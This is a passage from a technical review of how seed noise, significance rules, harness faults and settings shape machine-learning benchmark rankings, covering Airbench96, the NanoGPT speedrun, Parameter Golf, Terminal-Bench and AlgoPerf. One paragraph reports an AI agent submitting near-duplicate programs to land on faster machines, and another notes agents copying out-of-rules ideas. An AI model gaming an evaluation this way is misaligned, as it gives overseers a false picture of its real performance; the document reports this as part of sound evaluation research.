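CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so ten seeds produce 100,000 predictions, and the gate requires 96,000 of them to be correct. Trial 60 missed the gate with 95,956 correct predictions. Trial 70, the winner, passed with 96,008, so nine more mistakes would have disqualified it.

How much the total varies by chance depends on the spread between seeds. Jordan trained three versions of the 94% recipe 10,000 times each and found standard deviations of 0.128, 0.124 and 0.116 points, with the smallest for the most accurate version. There is no such figure for Airbench96, but 0.12 is a reasonable guess. The standard error of a ten-seed mean is then

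$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.038 \text{ points}$$

The winner's margin of 0.008 is about a fifth of that. Even if its true mean were exactly 96.008%, a repeat with ten new seeds would fail with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.008}{0.038}\right) \approx 0.42$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 0.10 points, the probability is 40%. The true mean is also uncertain, because it comes from only ten seeds, and allowing for this raises the 42% to about 44%.

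The benefit of the shorter warmup is uncertain too. Trial 70's mean score was 0.052 points higher than trial 60's, and the standard error of that difference is 0.054. If the shorter warmup had no effect, a gain at least this large would appear about one time in six.

These errors in accuracy are small, but they can hide a speed difference as large as the one the agents found. In Jordan's Cutout runs, doubling training from 40 to 80 epochs added 0.34 points. If Airbench96 improves at a similar rate, one standard error equals the gain from about 8% more training. A ten-seed gate therefore can't reliably distinguish a recipe that is 4.59% more efficient from one that just trains for 4.59% less time.

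More seeds would help, though the number grows quickly as the margin shrinks. To detect a margin $\delta$ when runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, a researcher needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $z$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at p = 0.05. Jordan gives the example of a 0.02-point improvement with a spread of 0.14, which takes 133 runs. That is 11.1 hours of computing with a standard five-minute recipe but only 7.3 minutes with the fastest 94% recipe. For the winner's margin of 0.008 points and a spread of 0.12, the formula gives about 610 runs, or a little over four hours at 25 seconds each. Even then the test would succeed only about half the time, because the measured margin is as likely to fall below the true one as above it.

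Most of the variation in accuracy between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set rather than from differences in quality. Jordan estimated that networks from the 94% recipe would differ by only 0.029 points if they could be tested on unlimited similar images, compared with 0.128 on the actual test set. Two runs on opposite sides of the threshold may be almost equally good classifiers that happened to get different test images right.

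### Lucky passes in a long search

Testing many recipes makes the problem worse. Suppose a recipe's true mean is 95.96%, just below the gate. With a standard error of 0.038, it passes a ten-seed test about 15% of the time. If agents try ten different recipes like this, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. With twenty recipes, the chance rises to about 96%.

The benchmark then picks the fastest recipe that passed. Near the threshold, faster recipes tend to be less accurate, because shortening training also lowers accuracy. So the winner is more likely than an average passing recipe to have passed by luck. If it did, later trials that build on it start from a recipe that doesn't truly meet the target, and a recipe that does meet it may be unable to match its time.

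This calculation doesn't show that trial 70 was a lucky pass. The risk of a lucky pass depends on how many of the 81 rejected trials were close to 96%, since a recipe 0.2 points below that threshold would almost never pass. But the agents were deliberately working close to the threshold. The result would be more convincing if the winner had passed again with seeds not used to choose it. Fulcrum did something similar by running the recipes in its detailed comparison 200 times, which reduces the standard error to about 0.01 points.

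### The NanoGPT significance rule

The NanoGPT speedrun asks for more than an average on the right side of the line. An entrant must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean validation loss is at most 3.28. The natural test is a one-sided t-test. Its null hypothesis is that the true mean $\mu$ is too high, and the entrant has to reject it:

$$H_0: \mu > 3.28 \qquad\qquad t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

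Here $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses from the $n$ submitted runs. The entry passes if $t$ is larger than the 99th percentile of the t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

djdumpling measured a noise level of about 0.0014 nats using eight runs of the unmodified code. If that is the standard deviation of single runs, the required mean depends on the number of runs as follows.

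| Runs | $t$ must exceed | Mean loss must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.54 | 3.2768 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.2785 |
| 20 | 2.54 | 3.2792 |
| 100 | 2.36 | 3.2797 |

The fewer runs an entrant can do, the wider the margin they have to leave between their result and the threshold, which makes training take longer. To save computing time, djdumpling first ran each idea once, which was enough to eliminate about a third of them, and used eight runs for most of the rest.

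A recipe with a true mean of exactly 3.28 passes this test only 1% of the time, whereas one whose true mean is exactly at the Airbench96 gate passes that gate about half the time. Under the speedrun's rule, a ten-seed Airbench96 entry with a spread of 0.12 points would have needed a mean accuracy of about 96.11%, and trial 70 would clearly have failed.

The 1% limit on false passes applies to each test, so an entrant who tests many borderline recipes is more likely to get one. Adding runs one at a time and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.01 also raises the chance of a false pass.

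#### Records that missed the target

The speedrun waives the test for entries that change only how the code runs, because such changes shouldn't affect the loss. According to the Modded-NanoGPT project notes, this waiver let through records that missed the threshold. The holder of record 24 ran the statistics and found that records 23 and 24 had a mean loss of 3.281. Records 22 and 25 very probably missed the threshold too.

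The loss probably rose because of a change Jordan made, not because of the entrants. When he re-timed record 21 with a newer version of PyTorch, he also changed some constants used to convert the last layer to 8-bit numbers, expecting a slight improvement. The four records stayed valid, partly because undoing the change would probably fix them, and record 26 brought the loss back below 3.28.

Qiu and colleagues give a conversion from loss to computation. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it equates an excess of 0.001 nats with about 0.6% of the training, or one second of a three-minute run. Record 23 beat record 22 by only 0.7 seconds. The error probably didn't change the order of these records, since all four seem to have shared it, but an error in just one of them could have.

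#### Noise in the clock

The significance rule covers the loss but not the time. Record 28 beat record 27 by 0.3 seconds (0.005 minutes), about 0.2% of the run. The rules don't require an entrant to show that such a difference exceeds normal timing variation.

DAWNBench recorded how long a run took to first reach the target, so variation in learning also made the time vary. Coleman and colleagues found that in large MLPerf entries, the number of epochs needed could vary up to 45 times as much as the time per epoch. A speedrun entrant avoids most of this variation in time by fixing the number of steps in advance. Variation in learning then appears in the final loss, where the test can account for it, but machine speed still varies. In the same MLPerf entries, the standard deviation of the time per epoch ranged from about 0.2% to 2.6% of the mean. Those systems were much larger than one speedrun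 server, but even the low end of that range is as large as record 28's lead.

Entrants can exploit timing noise as well as lucky seeds. In Fulcrum's test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted slightly altered copies of the same program so that one might run on a faster machine. Selecting faster machines could cut the time of its best program by 2.3%, from 1.766 to 1.726 seconds, with no change in the training. Fulcrum therefore averaged its final measurements over many machines of the same type.

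The speedrun track with a fixed architecture avoids the problem by counting steps instead of seconds. Lucky seeds can still help, but Prime Intellect notes that results on this track, too, must pass a statistical test meant to stop entrants from picking favourable seeds.

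## How do faults and settings in the evaluation harness change results?

A significance test like the one in the NanoGPT speedrun guards against luck, but not against a harness that computes the wrong number. If the scoring code makes the same mistake on every run, running more seeds only makes the wrong score look more certain.

A fault is code that doesn't compute what it should, such as a byte counter that returns three for a single byte. A setting is a choice on which careful people can differ, such as how much preceding text the model sees when the harness scores a token. A fault makes the score wrong, while scores from two different settings are equally valid but measure slightly different things.

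In Parameter Golf, both a setting and a fault in the evaluation changed scores. The usual scoring method cut the validation text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, which gave each token about 512 tokens of context on average. Entrants replaced this with a window that moves forward 64 tokens at a time, so that each scored token has 960 tokens before it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this change lowered the score by 0.032 bpb without changing the model, although scoring needed 16 times as many passes through the model. By comparison, all the modelling work of the contest's last eight days lowered the best verified score by about 0.007 bpb. During those eight days, entrants also corrected an off-by-one error at document boundaries that had been making scores slightly worse.

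Whether such a change affects the winner depends on how evenly it falls on the recipes. The score of recipe $r$ under harness $e$ can be written as

$$S(r,e) = a(r) + c(e) + x(r,e)$$

Here $a(r)$ is the recipe's average score over all harnesses, $c(e)$ is the amount by which harness $e$ raises or lowers every recipe, and $x(r,e)$ is the extra help or harm that it gives to this recipe alone. When we subtract one recipe's score from another's, $c(e)$ cancels:

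$$S(A,e) - S(B,e) = \big[a(A) - a(B)\big] + \big[x(A,e) - x(B,e)\big]$$

A harness can get every score badly wrong and still rank the recipes correctly, but a much smaller error can reverse the order if it affects only one recipe.

### The Scylla byte count

The harness computes bpb by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. Parameter Golf entrants who brought a new tokenizer also supplied a table of how many bytes each token stood for. *Record* (simon-marcus, 2026), entered on 30 March 2026, reported 1.0806 bpb for a model with a 998-token tokenizer called Scylla. The accepted record was 1.1194 bpb.

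Two other entrants found within a day or so that the table counted too many bytes. Part of the error came from 27 tokens that each stand for one raw byte. Such a byte is not valid text on its own, so the decoder prints a three-byte replacement symbol, and the table listed three bytes instead of one. Another 38 tokens remove the space before the next token. For example, the table counted three bytes for " he", but after a token that capitalizes it and removes the space, the output is "He", which has two.

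One of the two entrants, dexhunter, compared the byte totals on the full validation set. The text had 151,080,633 bytes, but the table gave 157,319,779, which is 4.13% too many. The corrected score was about 1.126, slightly worse than the record that Scylla had seemed to beat by a wide margin. simon-marcus closed the entry and later withdrew it.

#### From 0.9485 to 1.1289

Another entrant, icryo, combined the same tokenizer and table with a stronger model and reported 0.9485 bpb, averaged over three seeds. In *Non-record*, andrewbaggio1 audited this result by running the same training code with the 27 byte counts corrected from three to one, and got 1.1289 bpb.

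| | Original run | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Validation tokens | 62,363,648 | 62,609,408 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.928 | 1.916 |
| Bits per byte | 0.9491 | 1.1289 |
| Implied bytes of text | 182.8 million | 153.3 million |

The last row follows from rearranging the formula for bpb:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{loss} \times \text{tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bpb}}$$

The audit's model predicts tokens only slightly better than the other model. The small differences in loss and token count almost cancel, so nearly all of the gap in bpb comes from dividing by 19% more bytes.

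The 27 tokens don't clearly explain all of that 19%, because the same table had overcounted the standard validation text by only 4.13%. For the audit, andrewbaggio1 also rebuilt the validation text from the original documents instead of converting it from the contest's tokenized files, so both the table and the text changed at once.

The audit's percentages are also inconsistent. andrewbaggio1 writes that the faulty table made the score look about 4% better and that byte accounting caused 93% of the gap. In the audit's breakdown, however, byte accounting makes up 0.133 of the 0.180 bpb gap, or 74%. Adding the 0.037 attributed to differences in text and token boundaries gives 94%, so the 93% may cover both. The remaining 0.010 is attributed to a difference in model quality, but this has the wrong sign, because the audit's model had the lower loss and should have narrowed the gap.

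Even 1.1289 is probably too favourable. The audit left the 38 space-removing tokens uncorrected, and the byte total it implies is still about 1.5% too high. If both runs used the standard text, their scores would be about 1.15 with the exact byte count. Similar models with the contest's standard tokenizer score 1.11 to 1.12, according to andrewbaggio1, so Scylla offered no advantage at either 1.1289 or 1.15.

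*Using Scylla*, the notes for a corrected version of the tokenizer, confirms that the original had two problems. The byte table was wrong, and the converted validation text differed from the official text. In the corrected version, the source text, the decoded text and the table all come to exactly 151,080,891 bytes. The corrected tokenizer needs 64.9 million tokens for this text, compared with 62.0 million for the standard one, so its tokens now cover slightly less text on average.

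#### The ruling

On 24 April, cocohearts, who was updating the leaderboard, proposed a list of recent records that included both Scylla entries. Three entrants objected, and cocohearts promised to check again. *Update README leaderboard with recent record submissions* (cocohearts, 2026), which went live on 26 April, includes a change labelled "Remove invalid Scylla record". Paudel and Sheshappanavar found no verified score below 1.0 in the contest.

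OpenAI reports that it independently reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard. Reproduction alone would not have exposed this fault, because the same code with the same table gives the same wrong score each time. A filter for implausibly low scores would have caught it only with a strict limit. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded scores below 0.9 from their analysis as suspected leaks of validation data, but that limit would not have excluded a score of 0.9485.

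The implied byte total is a better check, and it takes one line of arithmetic. Every entry uses the same validation text, which has 151 million bytes, so if an entry's loss, token count and bpb imply 183 million, at least one of them is wrong. dexhunter proposed a similar check on bytes per token for entries that share a tokenizer. It catches an unrelated fault in another group of entries, which counted some bytes twice and inflated the total by about 18%. A harness can avoid the problem by counting the bytes itself instead of relying on a table from the entrant.

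The error also spread before anyone removed it. *Using Scylla* lists four later entries that built on the tokenizer. More generally, OpenAI says that when an entry outside the rules scored unusually well, other entrants' AI agents sometimes copied the idea.

### Training libraries that weakened the baseline

Most researchers use shared libraries instead of writing their own training code. A fault in a library worsens every recipe that uses it, which may leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is more likely to change when the baseline and the new recipe use different libraries.

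An error that developers fixed in several common libraries in 2024 shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the library splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and combines the gradients before the optimizer takes a step. This is called gradient accumulation, and the result should be the same as for the whole batch at once. The libraries averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct mean is

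$$\frac{100 \times 2.0 + 900 \times 1.0}{1000} = 1.1$$

but the average of the two averages is 1.5. Each token in the short micro-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, explain that the error came from pretraining code, where the two calculations agree because every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. In fine-tuning, answers vary in length, so the calculations almost always differ. The error remained in some libraries after the 2024 fixes. The developers of verl, a reinforcement learning library, corrected it in November 2025, and OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it when the paper was written in 2026.

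They found a more damaging fault in DeepSpeed, which many other libraries use to save GPU memory. From September 2024, its option for running the optimizer on the CPU passed on only the gradient of the first micro-batch and silently dropped the others. Training still ran, but most of each batch had no effect.

This fault affected a dispute about how to teach language models to reason. The standard recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Several papers proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard recipe. Many of them compared their method with a fine-tuning baseline trained through OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, while the mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed.

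Limozin and colleagues corrected each fault separately and retrained the fine-tuning baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over six tests and three seeds.

| Fine-tuning baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed optimizer corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation in verl | 53.8 |

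The agreement between the last two rows is good evidence that the corrected code is right, because the two libraries implement the training independently.

With reinforcement learning added, the corrected standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests. SRFT had the best published score among the five mixed methods, 53.2. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT still scored higher than the corrected recipe, 62.5 to 59.9.

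The reversal is fairly convincing, but the comparison is not perfectly matched, because Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods, with one seed each, and took the other scores from the original papers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a more general model, they report a much larger lead of 22.2 points. Earlier papers used a simpler prompt for that model because it could not follow the full one, so the prompt may account for some of this lead. Limozin and colleagues think poor fine-tuning caused the model's difficulty with the full prompt.

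The fine-tuning baseline in the SRFT paper was weak because its learning rate was ten times lower than in the other papers and its batch size was twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones. The usual settings reduced SRFT's lead over the baseline from 7.6 points to 2.1. Poor tuning had lowered the baseline's score by 5.5 points, about as much as the two software faults together (5.7). A reader who sees only a baseline score of 48.3 can't tell whether poor tuning or software faults lowered it.

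### How common are harness faults?

Some faults affect which runs count. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a harness of about 3,700 lines, with one part in Python and another in Go, that they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had computed, and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. They missed this in automated tests and when reading the output, and found it only by examining the database. They don't report how much it changed the scores, but a recipe that often crashes would gain the most from such a fault.

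An odd result can also be genuine. Scores in the same harness kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result because the AI agent always chose the same text-embedding model, which could not score higher. Gilda and Gilda had suspected another fault. An entrant's own code can also contain faults, such as the batch-normalization error in one AlgoPerf submission.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best available survey of problems in evaluation harnesses. It classifies 16,560 issues that users reported on GitHub for 57 harnesses. Most were labeled by language models, whose labels agreed closely with those of human readers. Scoring errors made up 8.3% of the issues. Missing features, poor documentation and missing input checks were each more common, and together made up 61.7%. Of the issues in the stage where the harness computes scores, 25.9% were errors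 in the algorithm.

The 8.3% does not estimate the chance that a given score is faulty, because the issues include feature requests and questions, and a harness with many users gets more reports than one with few. The survey probably understates scoring errors relative to other issues, because it covers only what someone noticed. A missing feature is obvious to whoever needs it, but a scoring error may only shift a score slightly, and nobody knows the correct score in advance.

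Few harnesses do much to help users notice when a fault or setting has changed a result. Zhao and colleagues found that only 22.8% report any uncertainty around a score, and only 8.8% warn the user when a score drops between runs.

### Baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

A harness without faults can still favour the new recipe if its settings suit the baseline badly. This has been a particular problem in papers on reinforcement learning, which usually compare a language model's score on mathematics problems before and after training. The model gets credit only if its answer is correct and the harness can find it in the text:

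$$\text{score} = P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{readable} \mid \text{correct})$$

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but writes its final answer in the expected form only 70% of the time. Its score is 42%. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the harness can read, which strongly encourages the model to use that form. If the model still solves 60% after training but now uses the expected form 98% of the time, it scores 58.8%. The reported gain would be 16.8 points, although the model is no better at mathematics.

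The prompt format can produce this effect. Developers train chat models with special markers around each message, so a prompt without them differs from the training data. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that leaving the markers out lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, and that a prompt written for mathematics gave the best results. Some models without instruction tuning do better without any template, so using one format for all models isn't necessarily fair.

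Answer extraction can also change results. A harness that compares strings exactly will reject "1/2" when the answer key has "0.5". Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

The limit on output length matters because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the harness cuts a model off before it answers, the problem is marked wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores, especially on problems that need long solutions. A recipe that teaches shorter reasoning would have an advantage under a tight limit, even if it solved no more problems than other recipes when all had enough tokens to finish.

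#### The 2025 critique

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025. Some made surprising claims, such as that training on random rewards or on a single example improved a model. Most of the seven papers reported a much lower score before training than the model's developers or standardized evaluations had reported for the same model. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation.

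*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* argues that better settings could have produced these gains without any training. These settings include the correct format, better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token) and a few worked examples in the prompt.

Training may still have helped when the baseline is low, but the size of the gain is unknown until someone evaluates both models with settings that suit them. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for many models, using the same software and hardware throughout and the best sampling settings for each model. The table shows some of the models that started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and each score is the average percentage solved over ten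 seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before reinforcement learning | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% for their three models, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of them. DeepScaleR did improve substantially on several tests. Reinforcement learning helped more when the starting model had not already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. For example, the Oat-Zero recipe raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, although the instruction-tuned version from that model's own developers scored 82.9%.

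Single runs on these tests are very noisy. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points across the models and tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues studied. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME score by as much as 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the evaluation software left R1-Distill-1.5B at 26.6 but lowered s1.1-7B from 22.2 to 17.7, which widened the gap between the two models from 4.4 points to 8.9. Chance may have contributed to this change because each score averages only three seeds.

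Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature separately for each model. As with learning rates, the comparison is then fair only if both models get the same tuning effort. A researcher who picks each temperature by the model's score on the test problems will overstate both scores.

### Memory and time limits

The machine that runs an evaluation can also affect the results. The Terminal-Bench benchmark has AI agents solve tasks at a computer's command line, and each task has a recommended amount of processor power and memory. Anthropic noticed that its scores on version 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it temporarily.

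*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes the experiment Anthropic then ran. Anthropic kept the model, agent software and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

| Resources | Tasks with infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Lowest |
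| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within noise of the strict setting (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points above the strict setting (p < 0.01) |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Success rates hardly rose, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the agents must also have been solving tasks in ways that were not possible with less memory.

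In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes if the memory limit is too low. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed even under a low limit. The memory limit therefore affects which model looks better. No single limit is correct, because a strict one rewards solutions that use little memory and a loose one rewards agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

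The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Segato recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory, stopping the task only if it reaches a higher limit, and choosing the two values so that scores at each agree within noise. Until benchmarks report such details, he advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so the size of the effect may differ for other models.

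Terminal-Bench's maintainers used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, in some cases because solutions had been published or because every current model solved the task every time.

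This approach works because Terminal-Bench is meant to measure whether an agent can do a task. In a benchmark like Parameter Golf, entrants compete partly on what they can do within the ten-minute limit, so a limit that nobody reaches would remove part of the competition. The designer can still remove limits that aren't meant to affect results, such as a memory setting that ends a training run because of a brief spike in memory use.

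Terminal-Bench users can now tell from the version number what to do with old scores. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks or their environment have changed and everyone has to rerun them. A change in the second number means only the grading has changed, so saved results can be graded again. A change in the third leaves scores valid. If the NanoGPT speedrun used a similar scheme, readers could see from the version numbers that the three official times for record 21 were not directly comparable.

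### Why a stable ranking can still leave the winner uncertain

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much these faults and settings affect rankings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They write that in agent benchmarks generally, instructions can prescribe too much, solution checks can specify too little, and outside software can change after the benchmark's release. After they corrected the defects in version 2.1, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders.

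Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 language models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations of the harness. The configurations differed in the order of the options, the wording and layout of the prompt, and the scoring method. In 24 of them the model wrote its answer, and in the other two the harness compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each option. Gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration.

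Part of the explanation is what a rank correlation measures. For $n$ agents without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moves. Suppose that 19 agents swap places in neighbouring pairs, first with second, third with fourth, and so on, leaving only the last where it was. Nine pairs have then reversed, including the top two, and $\sum d_i^2 = 18$. The correlation is still 0.984. The value that Buchanan and colleagues found corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places. It shows that strong agents stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom, which is useful to know, but it says little about whether the leader is really better than the runner-up.

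The two studies also changed different things. Correcting a broken task tends to help every agent that could have solved it, so much of the change is in the shared term $c(e)$, which cancels in a comparison. Parupudi's configurations affected models very differently. Across them, the gap between highest and lowest score was 58 points for gemma4-31b and 18.5 points for mixtral-8x7b. This kind of variation is part of $x(r,e)$ and can reorder the models. The scoring method had the largest effect, ahead of the prompt format and the order of the options.

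Buchanan and colleagues also found in their own data that replacing one agent program with another, while keeping the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the second program mostly needed more time.

#### How fragile is the order?

Parupudi compared 11 pairs of models adjacent on the leaderboard under 26 configurations. On average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbours came from questions that at least one of the two models got right under some configurations and wrong under others. On the remaining questions, five pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and the other two had differences that cancelled out.

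This evidence against leaderboards is weaker than it may seem. The test for a robust question is very strict, and no model answered more than 21.5% of the questions correctly under every configuration. The four pairs that differed on one question shared only 75 to 158 robust questions out of 3,679. Many of these are probably so easy or so hard that we would expect neighbouring models to agree on them. A real difference in ability would show up mostly on questions near the limit of what the models can do, where a different prompt can also change the answer. Parupudi doesn't claim that the models are equally capable.

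Two of the four possible winners are more plausible than the others. They came first in 24 of the 26 configurations, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two each won one configuration, by one question and by three. Mixtral-8x7b came first in one configuration, although it came 11th under the reference settings. Its best score in any configuration was 66.1%, so gemma4-31b must have fallen more than 21 points from its reference score of 88.0% in the one mixtral-8x7b won. A configuration that lowers the strongest model's score this much is probably a poor way to measure that model, even if people use it in practice.

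One recipe's lead over another should be judged against how differently the settings affect the two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give an example from SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they used the same agent program, but changing the program moved the score of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, by 9.5 points. Adding a search tool raised scores by only 2.1 to 2.2 points, but that was enough to reverse the order of two other models. These figures come from public leaderboards, where time and token budgets may also have differed, and the result from Buchanan and colleagues suggests that budgets can explain a large share of such gaps.

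Zhang and colleagues propose either using one disclosed harness for every model or testing every model under several harnesses and reporting how many pairs of models swap ranks. The second option is often practical for training recipes, because scoring a finished model again usually takes much less compute than training it. If recipe B leads by 2 points under one prompt format and trails by 1 under another, reporting only one format would hide the disagreement.

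## What happened when AlgoPerf fixed the hardware, the time limits and the tuning rules?

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf to deal with unequal tuning, mismatched machines and unreliable harnesses. Everyone competes under the same rules so that entries differ only in their training algorithms. The rules settled many of the usual disputes, but in the 2026 results the ranking still depended on software, near misses and the choice of tasks.

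### Why the rules cover tuning

Dahl and colleagues simulated 20-trial searches for AdamW's hyperparameters in two ranges, one inside the other. The narrower range gave better typical results on all eight tasks of the original benchmark. On one image-classification task, the median error was 22.0% with the narrower range and 23.6% with the wider one.

The search can also determine which optimizer wins. NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum, which slightly changes how it uses past gradients. The table shows both optimizers' scores on AlgoPerf's scale from 0 to 1 with three kinds of search.

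| Search | AdamW | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Range with momentum fixed at its default | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| Range that includes momentum | 0.600 | 0.850 |
| List of 20 settings that had worked on at least one task | 0.725 | 0.836 |

A researcher could use these numbers to report that NAdamW wins easily, that the two optimizers are level, or that AdamW wins 0.725 to 0.600. AlgoPerf therefore requires each entry on its external-tuning track to include its own hyperparameter search range or list.

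A single task would not be enough either. In another experiment, Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum had a test error of 3.8%, and AdamW had 4.1%. When they changed the stride with which the network's last block moves across the image, Nesterov momentum's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding a learning-rate warmup brought Nesterov momentum back to 3.8%.

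### What an entrant may change

An entry consists of five functions, one for each part of training that entrants may change. AlgoPerf's code handles everything else, including the model, the data loading and the timer. Entrants may not modify the compiler or substitute faster GPU routines for standard operations, since such changes could speed up any algorithm. They may implement their own update rule as efficiently as they can, which mattered for Muon.

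Only the batch size may differ from task to task, because optimizers need different amounts of memory. An entry may treat one type of layer differently from another, but it may not use layer shapes to recognize a task and load settings stored for that task. A jury decides on entries that follow the wording of the rules but violate their purpose.

The two tuning tracks correspond to two kinds of user. On the external-tuning track, the user has several machines and can try settings in parallel. The organizers run a search on each task, record the time of the fastest successful trial, repeat the search with new seeds and take the median. Dahl and colleagues planned 20 trials per search, but the first competition's organizers cut this to five, mainly to save computing time. On the self-tuning track, the user has one machine, and an entry currently gets 1.5 times the external track's time limit.

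It is hard for a single hyperparameter setting to do well on every task. Dahl and colleagues tested 100 settings for each of four optimizers, and every setting did at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best setting for that task.

The targets are also hard to reach. For each of the original tasks, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings of each of four standard optimizers, using three-quarters of the time limit. They retrained the best setting 20 times and used its median validation result as the target. An entrant gets the full time limit, but must match the best of 800 trials with far less tuning per task.

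### How AlgoPerf combines the times into one score

For each task, the organizers divide an entry's time by the fastest time that any entry achieved:

$$r_{s,w} = \frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}}$$

Here $t_{s,w}$ is the time that entry $s$ takes to reach the target on task $w$. An entry that misses the target has an infinite time. The entry's performance profile, $\rho_s(\tau)$, is the share of tasks on which its ratio is at most $\tau$. The benchmark score is the area under this curve between 1 and 4, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

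$$B_s = \frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau$$

This is the same as scoring each task $(4-r)/3$ if the ratio $r$ is below 4 and 0 otherwise, then averaging over tasks. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have two tasks and two entries.

| Entry | Time on task 1 | Time on task 2 | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minutes | Target missed | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 0.83 and 1 | 0.92 |

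B wins because it reaches both targets, even though A is faster on the first task. Now suppose a third entry, C, takes 120 minutes on task 1 and only 20 on task 2. B's ratio on task 2 rises to 5, so it gets no points there and its score falls to 0.42. A keeps its 0.50 and moves ahead of B, although neither entry's training times have changed.

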